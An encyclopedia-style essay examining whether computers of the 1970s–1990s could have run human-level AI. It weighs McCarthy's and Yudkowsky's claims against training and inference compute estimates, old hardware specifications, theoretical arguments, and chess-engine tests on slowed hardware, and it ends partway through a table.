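# Training compute, inference compute and whether older computers were adequate for AI

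## The claim that old computers were fast enough, and what a trained model costs to make and to run

The hardware-sufficiency claim is that computers of some past date were already powerful enough for human-level artificial intelligence (AI), and that only the right program was missing. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave the field its name, held this view about the machines of roughly 1970. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made similar but looser remarks about personal computers of the 1980s and 1990s. The claim is of new interest because small language models now run on machines of that age. But training those models took more computing power than anyone had in 1970 or 1995, so it matters whether the claim was about the computing power needed to run an AI or to make one.

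### What McCarthy and Yudkowsky said

In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for lay readers, McCarthy (2007) discussed whether computers are fast enough to be intelligent. He wrote that some people thought much faster computers were needed as well as new ideas, but he thought the computers of 30 years before "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them".

Counting back thirty years from the 2007 revision gives 1977, but the sentence is older. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2000), which Ray Kurzweil's website republished in 2001, contains it word for word. *What is AI?* (McCarthy, 1999), a machine-translated copy of the revision of 23 November 1999, gives the same answer with the same thirty years. McCarthy evidently left the interval unchanged as he revised the text, so in the earliest of these versions the claim refers to computers of about 1969.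 The fastest computer of that year, Control Data's CDC 7600, had a peak of about 36 million arithmetic operations per second, compared with 160 million for the Cray-1 of 1976. But McCarthy named no machine and gave no calculation, so a factor of four or five is probably well within the vagueness of what he meant.

McCarthy's reason was that programs "have plenty of speed and memory" but their abilities are limited to the mechanisms that their designers understand well enough to write down. He concluded that if a computer needs a great deal of computation to do a task as well as a person, its designers do not yet understand how to do the task efficiently. In chess, for example, programs had reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and he expected that a better grasp of how people play would allow programs of human strength with far less computing.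 Go programs were still very weak, which he also attributed to a missing mechanism, the human habit of splitting a position into parts, analysing each one and then working out how they interact.

*AI will be simple* makes the sweeping claim that if AI takes 200 years to achieve, the hardest part of the eventual textbook to write will be explaining why nobody thought of it 200 years earlier. Logic had similar delays that had nothing to do with the speed of machines. Leibniz invented binary numbers but not propositional calculus, the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", which George Boole developed about 150 years later. Boole in turn did not invent predicate calculus, which can also express "all" and "some".

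On this view, a person who understands the task writes the program. McCarthy also considered an alternative, a "child machine" that would improve by reading and by experience. He wrote that people had proposed it many times since the 1940s and that it would eventually work, but that programs did not yet understand language well enough to learn much from reading. He did not estimate how much computing such learning would take.

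Others thought the hardware had to come first. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI had been held back by the lack of computers with roughly the power of a brain. Vernor Vinge wrote in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* that it was probably foolish to expect human-equivalent machines before such computers existed, unless one was willing to let them run slowly.

Yudkowsky's remarks come from a typed conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, about whether governments could control advanced AI as they had controlled nuclear weapons (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). Ngo asked how much people could gain on existing hardware by improving algorithms alone, and pointed to an OpenAI estimate of a 44-fold gain over seven years. Yudkowsky first replied that with a superintelligence's abilities "you can probably do human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", an Intel processor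 from 1982. He added that he did not know whether the result would have less fine motor control.

Ngo then narrowed the question to what human researchers could do in, say, a decade without changing the hardware. Yudkowsky answered that it would not surprise him if "human ingenuity asymptoted out at AGI on a home computer from 1995". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system with the broad abilities of a person, and "asymptoted out" means that progress would level off there. He did not know whether getting fairly close to that point would take "more like a hundred years or a thousand years".

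The two remarks differ in strength. The one about the 286 concerns what a mind far more intelligent than ours could achieve, and such a mind would presumably do its design work on a different, much larger machine. The one about the 1995 computer concerns what people could achieve given centuries. Neither implies that anyone could have built such an AI in 1982 or 1995.

Yudkowsky did not argue for either figure, both of which concern a program that nobody has, but earlier in the conversation he explained why he distrusted the usual way of getting much higher ones. He had in mind an estimate from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which used the human brain as a guide and arrived at a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable numbers, trained for 10¹³ steps at 10¹⁶ operations a step, for a total of 10²⁹ operations. He compared this to estimating a machine's electricity use from a human being's. Both consume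 watts, but they put them through such different steps that you can learn almost nothing about one figure from the other. He also doubted that training massive networks, the known method that the high estimate assumes, is the most efficient way to turn computation into intelligence.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes took up these remarks two years later and could find no written justification for them. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) doubts the 286 claim, mainly because the chip can address so little memory, and considers a newer machine instead. He gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 would be enough for human-level AGI at human speed. By "human-level" he means able to do science like the mathematician John von Neumann, which is a high bar. He also makes the generous assumptions that somebody already knows how to build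 and train the system and has spent a few years making it more efficient.

Byrnes says he is estimating the compute needed to run an AGI, not what it takes to train or program one. McCarthy's sentence doesn't make this distinction explicit. The compute needed to run an AGI matters to Byrnes for practical reasons, because governments could perhaps monitor an algorithm that needs thousands of specialised chips but could hardly monitor one that fits on a gaming PC. The 286 is irrelevant to that question, so he doesn't consider it further.

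### How a language model is made and used

The systems now relevant to the old claim are mostly language models, which are programs that continue a piece of text. A language model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one and adds it to the text. It repeats this step for each token of its answer, so a long answer takes many steps.

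The code that does this is short. A good model differs from a useless one almost entirely in its parameters, also called weights. These are numbers that the program uses, through multiplication and addition, to compute the next token from the text so far. A toy model has a few thousand of them, and a large one has hundreds of billions or more. No programmer chooses their values or could say what most of them should be, so a trained model is very different from the programs McCarthy had in mind.

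Training sets the model's weights, which start out random. The computer takes a passage from a large stock of text, calculates the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have increased that probability. It then adjusts every weight a little in the better direction and repeats the process with more text. After billions or trillions of tokens, the model predicts text well, which requires a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning.

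Using the finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and the computer only does the forward calculation from text to next token. Inference needs no training text or corrections, and a copy of the weights is enough to run the model on any machine that can hold them and do the arithmetic.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model's weights, and inference compute is the number used each time somebody runs the model. Both are measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. A slow machine can perform any number of FLOP given enough time, so training compute rules a machine out only if training would take too many years. Inference has a tighter time limit, because a person talking to a program will wait only seconds, or at most minutes, for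 a reply.

### Two rules of thumb

Two short formulas give both costs with fair accuracy. Jared Kaplan and colleagues set them out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that the model processes in training. Then

- generating one token takes about 2N operations;
- training takes about 6ND operations.

The first rule follows from how a layer of the network works. It takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list, in which each number is a weighted sum of the inputs. Computing these sums takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a pass through the whole model takes 2N operations. Reading a token of the user's question takes as many operations as writing a token of the answer.

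Training begins with the same forward pass, which takes 2N operations per token. A backward pass then runs through the layers from last to first and makes two calculations at each. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights, which shows how to adjust them. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to correct the layer before it. Over all the layers, each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes 4N operations per token and the whole step takes 6N, or 6ND over D tokens.

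Dividing one rule by the other gives the relation on which the rest of the argument depends:

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

Training a model takes as much computation as generating three times as many tokens as it saw in training. The ratio of training compute to the compute needed to generate one token is therefore the same for a large model and a small one trained on the same amount of text.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the first rule, it uses 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate each token, and by the second, its training took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The compute used for training would be enough to generate 900 billion tokens. One copy writing ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, would need more than 2,800 years to generate that many.

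The rules are approximations. They omit part of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, and this part grows with the length of the text. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, N in both formulas should count only the weights in use. If training goes over the same text twice, D counts it twice. 6ND covers only the training run that succeeded, and leaves out the failed runs and small experiments the developers learned from, as well as the compute used for any other model that supplied training text.

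Running a model takes less total compute than training it only if use is limited. A company with many millions of customers can easily pass 3D tokens, after which its total inference compute exceeds its training compute. This hardly matters for the claim that old computers were fast enough, which concerns whether one machine could run one copy.

Training also needs more memory than running a model does. To run a model, a computer needs memory for the weights and some working space, and programmers can round each weight to one byte, or even half a byte, with a modest loss of quality. Training needs more precise numbers, and the common method stores four for every weight: the weight itself, the latest correction, and two running averages of past corrections. At four bytes each, that is 16 bytes per weight, before counting the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. A machine with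 just enough memory to run a model at one byte per weight may therefore be able to train only a model with a sixteenth as many weights.

### The machines

The table lists the computers that come up most often in arguments about whether old computers were fast enough for AI. Makers and users usually rated small machines in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and scientific computers in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second). All figures are rounded. Those for the Cray-1 and the Pentium II are theoretical peaks, and those for the last two machines are results on Linpack, a benchmark that times the solution of a large system of equations.

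| Machine | Date | Speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-11, minicomputer | 1970 | 0.3 to 1 MIPS, depending on the model | 64 KB directly addressable; up to 4 MB on the largest later model |
| Cray-1, supercomputer | 1976 | 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP/s | up to 8 MB |
| Intel 286, PC processor | 1982 | 1 to 2.5 MIPS | at most 16 MB; 1 MB or less in most PCs |
| Intel 486, PC processor | 1989 | about 20 MIPS at launch | usually 4 to 16 MB |
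| Pentium II, PC processor | 1997 | 2 to 4.5 × 10⁸ FLOP/s | usually 32 to 128 MB |
| ASCI Red, supercomputer | 1997 | 1.1 × 10¹² FLOP/s | about 600 GB |
| BlueGene/L, supercomputer | 2005 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | about 32 TB |

MIPS and FLOP/s do not convert neatly. An instruction may only move a number, and a basic PDP-11 or 286 had no floating-point hardware, so a single floating-point multiplication could take dozens of instructions or more. Programmers can avoid some of this overhead by using whole numbers. Even so, a 1 MIPS machine does well under a million useful operations a second on a neural network.

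Thirty years before the oldest version of McCarthy's text is just before the first row of the table, while thirty years before the latest version is late enough to include the Cray-1. Yudkowsky's home computer from 1995 falls between the 486 and the Pentium II. A good home computer of 1997 had a higher peak speed than the Cray-1 and several times its memory, but the largest supercomputer that year was about four thousand times faster than the home computer. The table includes both supercomputers and home computers because a model can be trained on one machine and run on another.

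To apply the table and the two rules to an invented example, suppose a model has one million weights and trains on 100 million tokens. Each generated token takes 2 × 10⁶ FLOP, so a Cray-1 at its peak could produce 80 tokens a second. Training takes 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which would take the same machine 43 days of continuous running. The weights fit in one megabyte for running but need about 16 megabytes for training, twice the Cray-1's memory. Real programs seldom reach peak speed, so generation and training would both take longer, but the ratio between their times would stay about the same.

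### The rescue argument

McCarthy could be defended on the grounds that training a model takes far more computing than running it. On this defence, the objection that modern AI needed vastly more computing than the 1970s had relies on figures for training, whereas McCarthy was talking about a machine that already had its program.

1. Running a trained model takes far less computing than training it.
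2. Some model able enough to count as human-level AI would run on the old machine.
3. The old claim was about running an AI and not about producing one.

Therefore the old claim was true.

The first premise restates the 3D relation, which compares training compute with inference compute but doesn't show that either is small. Running GPT-3 takes little compute only in comparison with training it. At 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, a Cray-1 at peak speed would need 36 minutes for each token, and the weights, at one byte each, would fill its memory more than twenty thousand times over. The defence therefore requires a model that is both much smaller and much more capable than GPT-3.

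The second premise is that an "able enough" program exists, in the sense that a very large prime number exists before anybody has found it. "Able enough" must mean the same thing here as in the old claim, and for McCarthy the ultimate aim of AI was a program that matches people at solving problems and getting things done in the world. A 286 with all the memory it can address holds about 134 million bits, and each way of setting those bits to 0 or 1 is a possible program together with its data. Applied to that machine, the premise is that at least one of the settings would be a human-level intelligence running at a useful speed, even if nobody could find it.

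A defender can support the third premise with the wording of the two claims. McCarthy was answering a question about whether computers are fast enough to be intelligent, which sounds like a question about a machine in operation, and he treated the program as the missing part when he said "if only we knew how to program them". Yudkowsky left the writing of his 286 program to a superintelligence and set no limit on the resources that might take. If all three premises hold, no amount of training compute counts against either claim.

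## Three meanings of adequate hardware: running, producing and discovering the program

According to the third premise of the rescue argument, McCarthy and Yudkowsky were talking about running an AI, not making one. Whether that is right depends on what it means to call a computer powerful enough for a program that nobody has. It could mean that the computer would run the program well enough if someone supplied it, that people of the time could have made the program with the computers they had, or even that they would have worked out how. People who argue about old hardware easily confuse these meanings, so each needs an exact definition. The definitions below refer to a machine of a certain date and a task, such as holding a sensible conversation.

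- The machine has running adequacy if some program, together with its data, fits in its memory and makes it do the task.
- It has production adequacy if people who already knew the right method could have made such a program within ten years, on the computers that a well-funded project of that date could get.
- It has discovery adequacy if people with those computers, starting from what they knew at the time, would have found a method they could carry out within a few decades.

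The limits of ten years and a few decades are arbitrary, but without some limit the definitions would exclude almost nothing. The project may use computers other than the one in question, because somebody can make a program on a supercomputer and run it on a PC. Discovery adequacy implies production adequacy, which implies running adequacy, but neither implication works in reverse. A machine may be able to run a program that nobody of its time could have made, and people may have had computers good enough to make a program but never thought of the method.

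A machine may be able to run a program at any speed at all, or at a useful speed. Only claims about useful speed are worth arguing over, because "at any speed" is a very weak condition. McCarthy pointed out that computers can simulate any other kind of machine. With enough tape for the weights, a CDC 7600 of 1969 could run GPT-3. It could also train GPT-3, in about 280 million years at its peak speed. If time is ignored, any general-purpose computer with enough storage is adequate for everything, and the difference between running a model and training one doesn't matter.

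How fast a computer must be to be useful depends on the task. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* mentions the objection that a 286 would be too slow to process a video feed, because it would have to do at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame. Even coarse video of 320 by 240 pixels, at 25 frames a second and three operations a pixel, needs almost six million operations a second, more than twice what the fastest 286 in Intel's own range could do. The same machine could take much longer to answer typed questions and still be useful, because a person can wait for the reply.

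### What McCarthy and Yudkowsky asserted

McCarthy was answering a question about whether computers are fast enough to be intelligent, so he was asserting running adequacy at a useful speed. His condition, "if only we knew how to program them", also implies production adequacy. A driver who says she would arrive on time if only she knew the way implies that she has enough petrol. McCarthy likewise implied that only knowledge was missing and that people who had it could have gone on to make the program, so the third premise is wrong about him.

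A defender could reply that "knew how to program them" may just mean "had the program". On that reading, a laboratory that understood the whole training method and lacked only the computing power to carry it out would count as not knowing how to program its machine. The reading is possible but strained, because engineers who know how to build a dam still know how when they can't get the concrete.

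McCarthy did not claim that older computers were adequate for discovering the program. He reported in the same text that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, so nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. Nothing in his answer suggests that having a 1970 computer would have brought those ideas closer.

Yudkowsky's remark about the 286 fits the third premise well because he spoke of "human-speed" intelligence, which concerns whether the hardware can run the program at a useful speed. He left the task of producing the program to a superintelligence.

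Yudkowsky's remark about the 1995 home computer is harder to classify. Ngo had cited a 44-fold gain in training efficiency, which OpenAI measured by how much less computing it took to train an image-recognition network to a fixed accuracy. He and Yudkowsky were also discussing who could build AGI if governments controlled the chips used for training. Yudkowsky then said that after another change of method as large as deep learning, the great powers would need to lock down individual graphics processors. That worry is mainly about people making an AGI on modest hardware, so the 1995 remark probably covers production as well as running, though he may have meant only running. He clearly did not mean that the hardware was adequate for discovery, since he allowed a hundred or a thousand years for finding the method.

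### A tape, a table and a very slow program

An invented case shows how much more computing it can take to produce a program than to run it. Suppose that in 1975 a computing laboratory receives a magnetic tape with the finished weights of a small language model, along with a few pages of code for using them. The model has two million weights of one byte each, and its makers trained it on a billion tokens. The laboratory owns a CDC 7600 with the largest memory on offer, which can hold the weights. Each token takes four million operations, so at peak speed the machine generates nine tokens a second. The training took 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, which would occupy the same machine for more than ten years, even if it had enough memory.

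Within an hour the staff can show that their computer has running adequacy for whatever this model can do. This doesn't show whether the computer could have produced the model. If the courier had brought a letter explaining the training method, together with the billion tokens of text, they would have known exactly what to do but would still have needed a decade of computing. If no courier had come, they would have lacked the method as well. Running a modern model on an old computer today likewise tests only running adequacy, because the model arrives already trained.

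The laboratory's staff would still learn from the tape that layers of multiplication and addition can produce sentences, and they could copy the network's structure from the code. So a tape meant only to help them run the program would also help a good deal with discovering it, and least with producing it.

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine for which almost all the work is done before anyone uses it. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is only a capacity for sensible replies. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, had proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagined a list of every possible one-hour conversation in which the machine's side sounds sensible. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations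 that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. It narrows the list again after each further remark until the hour ends. Block concluded that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott analyzed the machine in detail in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). If programmers arrange the conversations as a branching tree, with one prepared reply to each possible remark, the machine only has to follow a branch each time the judge types. It would then answer too quickly to pass for a person, who would need time to divide 40,803 by 203, for example, so the table must also store pauses.

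A 286 could do that much work, but no machine could hold the table. McDermott allows the judge 500 characters a turn. With an alphabet of 50 characters, that gives about 10⁸⁴⁹ possible opening remarks, each needing a reply, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Speed alone is therefore a poor test of hardware, since a program can need almost no speed and an impossible amount of storage. David Dowe and Alan Hájek, whose work McDermott discusses, wanted to add to Turing's test a requirement that the program be of reasonable size, and any claim that an old computer was adequate needs the same requirement.

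McDermott does not accept the toaster verdict. Somebody might produce the table by applying automatic transformations to a working model of a mind, replacing its calculations with stored results. The table would then be an optimised version of the original, and McDermott sees no reason to deny it any mental states one would grant the original. The hardware question doesn't depend on who is right, because on either view somebody or something has to work out the replies beforehand. McCarthy's view does matter, and he would hardly have accepted a table as the missing program. According to McDermott, he was the first to mention such a table, in passing, in 1956, and that same year he and Claude Shannon held that a definition of thinking must take account of how a machine reaches its answers.

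At the opposite extreme is a short program that takes very long to run. In an afternoon, a programmer in 1975 could have written a program that tests every possible setting of two million one-byte weights on a sample of text and prints the best. Given enough time, it would find a model that scored at least as well on the sample as the one on the tape, but there are 2 to the power of 16 million settings, so it would never finish. People in 1975 therefore knew how to program a computer to find good weights, but only in a sense that had no practical use. A training program is also short and slow, but it follows the slope of the error instead of trying every setting, so it finishes after 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations and saves the weights it found.

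A program can use extra storage to reduce computation, or vice versa, but an old machine is short of both. Byrnes suspects that the 16 megabytes a 286 can address are too few to hold the knowledge that human-level performance requires. He adds that the chip is probably too slow to compensate by rederiving knowledge whenever it needs it.

### Free strings and saved computing

In 1980 the computer scientists Richard Karp and Richard Lipton formalized something like the delivered tape. They studied machines that receive an extra string, called advice, along with the question. The advice may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself, so a single string has to serve for every question of that length. The theory includes measures of the advice's length and the machine's running time after receiving it, but not of the work needed to produce it.

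A trivial machine can run a solution that no computer of any date could have produced, if it is supplied with the right information, called advice. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. All programs can be numbered, so that a row of n ones stands for the question of whether program n stops. One bit of advice for each length, 1 for yes and 0 for no, is then enough for the machine to answer every such question correctly.

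Advice does not make every problem easy, though. Many scheduling and packing puzzles are NP-complete, and every known general method for solving such problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Karp and Lipton proved that if advice of moderate length (growing no faster than a fixed power of the question's length) made these problems quick to solve, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of problem classes thought to be increasingly hard, would collapse to its second level. Most theorists think that very unlikely. So a good advice string of moderate length may not exist, however much computation is available to find it, and the second premise of the rescue argument needs its own evidence.

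Weights resemble advice in that they are fixed before any question arrives and are the same for all questions. This is only an analogy, because Karp and Lipton were not writing about trained networks, and their theorems concern how requirements grow as questions get longer without limit, whereas a 286 has a fixed memory. McCarthy thought that computational complexity theory, which includes this work, was relevant to AI but had contributed less than people might have hoped.

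The theory of advice leaves out how much computation it took to produce the advice string. Charles Bennett, a physicist and computer scientist at IBM, proposed a way to measure this in *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988). In his view, a message can be valuable because its sender has done work that its receiver need not repeat. For example, a table of the moon's positions for the next century follows entirely from the laws of motion and the moon's position and speed today, but a navigator would much rather have the table than have to calculate it.

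Logical depth is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. A million zeros have a short description, and a computer can print them quickly. A million coin tosses have no description shorter than themselves, so the computer just copies them out. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) explains that both are shallow, whereas measures based on description length alone rate the coin tosses as highly complex. The moon table is deep because computing it from its short description takes a long time.

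*Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (2026) gives a definition that allows for what the receiver already has:

depth_t(x | y) = the smallest T(p) among programs p that output x when given y, with |p| ≤ K(x | y) + t

Here x is the object and y is what the receiver already has. The length of a program in bits is |p|, its running time is T(p), and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that turns y into x. The allowance t admits programs somewhat longer than the shortest, so that the result does not depend on a single very short but very slow program.

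The 2018 paper *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?* applies logical depth to everyday data and to the functions that neural networks compute. This use of the measure concerns how many sequential steps a network must take when someone runs it. A brief search found no work that applies logical depth to producing a network's weights, so the following application is new and informal.

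Let x be the two million weights on the courier's tape and y the billion tokens of text, and suppose that the training program, including the seed for its random starting weights, takes up 100,000 bits. If t is 100,000, the training program is certain to qualify, so the depth is at most 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. If t is a little over 16 million, a program that contains the weights and copies them out also qualifies, and the depth drops to about a second of computing. Allowing the program to contain the 16 million bits of weights therefore saves the laboratory up to ten years of computing.

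This depth is only an upper limit, since a cleverer training program of the same length might need a tenth of the time. Nobody can calculate the true depth because, as McCarthy noted, proving that a program is the shortest or close to it is an unsolvable problem. The laboratory also doesn't need these exact weights, only some that work as well, and those may take less computation to find. For a receiver without the text, the weights would probably be shallow by Bennett's measure. A training program would then have to contain the text, which is billions of bits long even after compression, so the shortest description of the weights is probably the weights themselves.

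### Programs that people write

Everything so far assumes that a computer produces the program by training. McCarthy expected people to write it, in which case producing it takes mostly thought. Turing had estimated how much storage might be needed. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and Turing inclined to the lower end because he believed that only a small part was used for the higher kinds of thinking. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits to do well in his test, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits.

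Turing also thought that computers were probably fast enough already, some twenty years before the computers McCarthy had in mind. He reasoned that the parts of a machine that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than the cells do. This reasoning is weak, since a brain has tens of billions of nerve cells working at once and a computer of 1950 did one thing at a time. His storage figure of 10⁹ bits also poses a problem for later versions of the claim. It equals 125 megabytes, about fifteen times the memory of a Cray-1 and more than seven times what a 286 can address, so either machine would have had to keep most of the program on disk.

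Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He estimated that at that rate about sixty people working steadily for fifty years, or 3,000 person-years, might finish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Within a generation, industry could muster that much labour. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, estimated that it took about 5,000 person-years. But Turing's sixty workers would have had to know what to write without the kind of specification that IBM's programmers had.

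If people can write the program, producing it takes no training compute. The machine has to hold the program and run it for testing, and any machine that can run it at a useful speed can do both. Hardware adequate for running a handwritten program is therefore nearly the same as hardware adequate for producing it, which may be why McCarthy saw no need to separate the two.

MYCIN, a medical program of 1974, is good evidence that this route works for some tasks. Its programmers questioned experts and turned the answers into rules for diagnosing bacterial infections of the blood and suggesting treatments. McCarthy wrote that it did better than medical students or practising doctors, as long as its users kept to its limits. Those limits were severe, because MYCIN had rules about bacteria, symptoms and treatments but no concept of a patient, a hospital or death, and the user had to supply the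 common sense. The programmers of Cyc later set out to write down common sense, and McCarthy described the result as a large but spotty collection of facts. He wrote that only "a few people" believed more such programs and bigger stores of facts would add up to human-level intelligence. So he was relying on a mechanism that no one had yet thought of, and MYCIN's success is little evidence of how much computing that mechanism would need.

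Turing thought that having sixty people write the program over fifty years was too slow, and wanted "some more expeditious method". He proposed writing a program for the mind of a child and then educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism would be simple enough to program easily. He assumed that the education would take about as much work as a human child's. Since the first child machine was unlikely to be good, the experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned and try another. This resembles evolution, but Turing expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that fixes it. He had tried to teach one such machine and did not consider the experiment a real success.

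Turing also saw that a pupil who learns only from rewards and punishments can receive at most one bit of information from each. At one reward or punishment a second, filling 10⁹ bits would take more than thirty years, so he wanted the teacher to be able to give instructions in some language as well.

Training a language model descends from Turing's proposal to educate a child machine. The learning program is short, the weights initially contain nothing learned, and the training text takes the place of schooling. Turing foresaw that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the pupil. He estimated the teacher's effort but not how much arithmetic the machine would have to do to learn.

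McCarthy left the same gap. He doubted that the programs of his day could learn much by reading, and he thought they could not yet learn most of what a child learns from physical experience. He also thought that an AI might one day raise its own intelligence by thinking about AI, but that no existing program was good enough to begin. He described all of these as limits of the programs. If a child machine turned out to be the way to human-level AI, the computing needed to educate it would be part of producing the program, and McCarthy gave no reason to think that a 1970 computer could have supplied it.

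### Heavy computation as a sign of ignorance

McCarthy held that if a program needs heavy computation to match people, its designers lack understanding. His examples, chess and Go, concern computation during play, but he could have applied the same principle to training. Designers who must use 10²³ operations to obtain a set of weights do not know how to write those weights down or how to reach them by a shorter path. On this view, training takes so much computation because its designers lack understanding, and people who understood more would need less.

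As McCarthy states it, the principle risks being impossible to refute, because every program that needs a lot of computation counts as proof that somebody failed to understand something. To be informative, it must allow that people could understand a task well and the task could still need a lot of computation.

A mathematical proof that every method for a task needs a great deal of computation would be the clearest such case. Computer scientists have proved this for some artificial problems, but not for conversation or scientific research. McCarthy discussed NP-complete problems, which most theorists believe are hard for any method. He observed that people often solve particular ones quickly but can't do so in general, so these problems aren't an example of people needing much less computation than machines.

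Evidence about the brain would also count, because the principle assumes that people do these tasks with little computation, and perhaps they don't. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that 10¹⁴ operations a second would be more than enough to match what the brain does. That is an upper estimate, but it is about 600,000 times the peak speed of a Cray-1. If human intelligence needs a large part of it, a program that uses as much may be about as efficient as people are, and its heavy computation would not show a lack of understanding. McCarthy could answer that much of the brain's activity is unrelated to the task, or that evolution found a wasteful way of doing it, but nobody knows how large either effect is.

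A third test is historical. If the principle is right, the computation needed for a given standard of performance should fall a long way as researchers understand a task better. Chess is suitable for checking this because it has a long record and people can run later programs on earlier machines. If decades of good ideas about a task reduced the computation needed only slightly, that would count against McCarthy's view.

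### What the appeal to training costs concedes

McCarthy's principle gives him a defence, but one that is hard to combine with the rescue argument. Someone who offers the rescue argument accepts that nobody in 1970 or 1995 had the computing power to make the program, but replies that the computers of the time could have run it. In that case, the laboratory that had the letter but not the tape could not have made the program, even though its staff knew exactly how. Hardware was then limiting production, and "if only we knew how to program them" is false, because knowing how would not have been enough.

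A defender of McCarthy can give up that half of his sentence and keep the other half, that the computers were fast enough to run an AI. That claim depends on the second premise, that a program both small enough and capable enough exists. Or the defender can keep the whole sentence and deny that producing the program ever needed so much computing. The large amount of computing used in training then no longer excuses McCarthy, and the defender has to explain it away by pointing to a method that needs less. Yudkowsky doesn't face this choice about the 286, since he never suggested that anyone could produce the program on machines of its time.

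Taking the first course also means conceding much to Moravec. If the rescue argument succeeds, he was wrong that running an AI takes a computer with roughly the power of a brain, but right that people needed much better computers before they could get the program.

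## Chess: a later program on an earlier machine

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It had 30 ordinary processors running at 120 MHz and 480 chips built only for chess, while a typical new home computer had a single Pentium II at 300 MHz. If McCarthy was right that heavy computation makes up for missing understanding, a better program should have been able to do the same with far less hardware. People can now test this by running later, better programs on older machines.

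Deep Blue and most strong programs since have worked by search. The program tries each of its legal moves, each reply to it, and so on for several moves ahead. It scores the positions at the end of these lines, then works backwards to find the move with the best outcome against the best replies. Alpha-beta search, known since the 1950s, avoids most of this work by dropping a move as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than a move already examined. A program can therefore improve on the same machine by spending less time on bad lines or by scoring positions more accurately.

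### Stockfish at the speed of a 486

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, Hippke tested a later chess program at the speeds of earlier machines. He chose Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016 with handwritten scoring rules, and slowed it down by limiting how many positions it could examine in a game. He ran about 10,000 games between the the full-speed program, slower versions of it and some older programs, and used the results to rate each version on the Elo scale, where a player 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. He then assumed a fixed thinking time per game, used old benchmarks of chess programs to convert positions examined into MIPS, and matched each speed to the year when a processor that fast went on sale.

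At about 100,000 MIPS, a modern speed, Stockfish 8 had a rating of around 3400. Its rating fell to 2850, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS, about 1,500 times slower. Intel's 100 MHz 486, introduced in 1994, runs at 70 MIPS. A desktop computer running Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, could therefore have played at the world champion's level three years before Deep Blue's win.

Hippke calls this a hardware overhang, meaning that computers are already powerful enough for a task but the programs make poor use of them. In chess it lasted roughly a decade. Stockfish 8 would have given owners of ordinary PCs a world-class opponent in the mid-1990s, but PC programs did not overtake the best human rating until 2006, according to AI Impacts, a research group that collects data on AI progress. That year Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, compared with Kasparov's 2851. AI Impacts doesn't count Deep Blue, because winning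 one match did not prove a higher rating.

The conversion to MIPS is rough, but Hippke put the error at perhaps 20% and certainly below 50%, which is small compared with a factor of 1,500. Memory is a bigger difference, because he kept it constant at up to 1 GB, while most 486 machines had 4 to 16 MB. But chess programs use spare memory mainly to remember positions they have already examined, and Hippke later wrote that the amount seems to change Stockfish's rating by only a few points. He also found that the better program's advantage was smaller at the speed of a 386, the 486's predecessor, because no program can do much on a machine that slow.

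Hippke repeated the test in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) and published the figures. He started with a machine on which Stockfish 8 examined 17.5 million positions per move and had a rating of 3302, then repeatedly halved the number of positions. The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points and the last lowered it by 335.

| Positions examined per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 |
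|---|---|
| 17,500,000 | 3302 |
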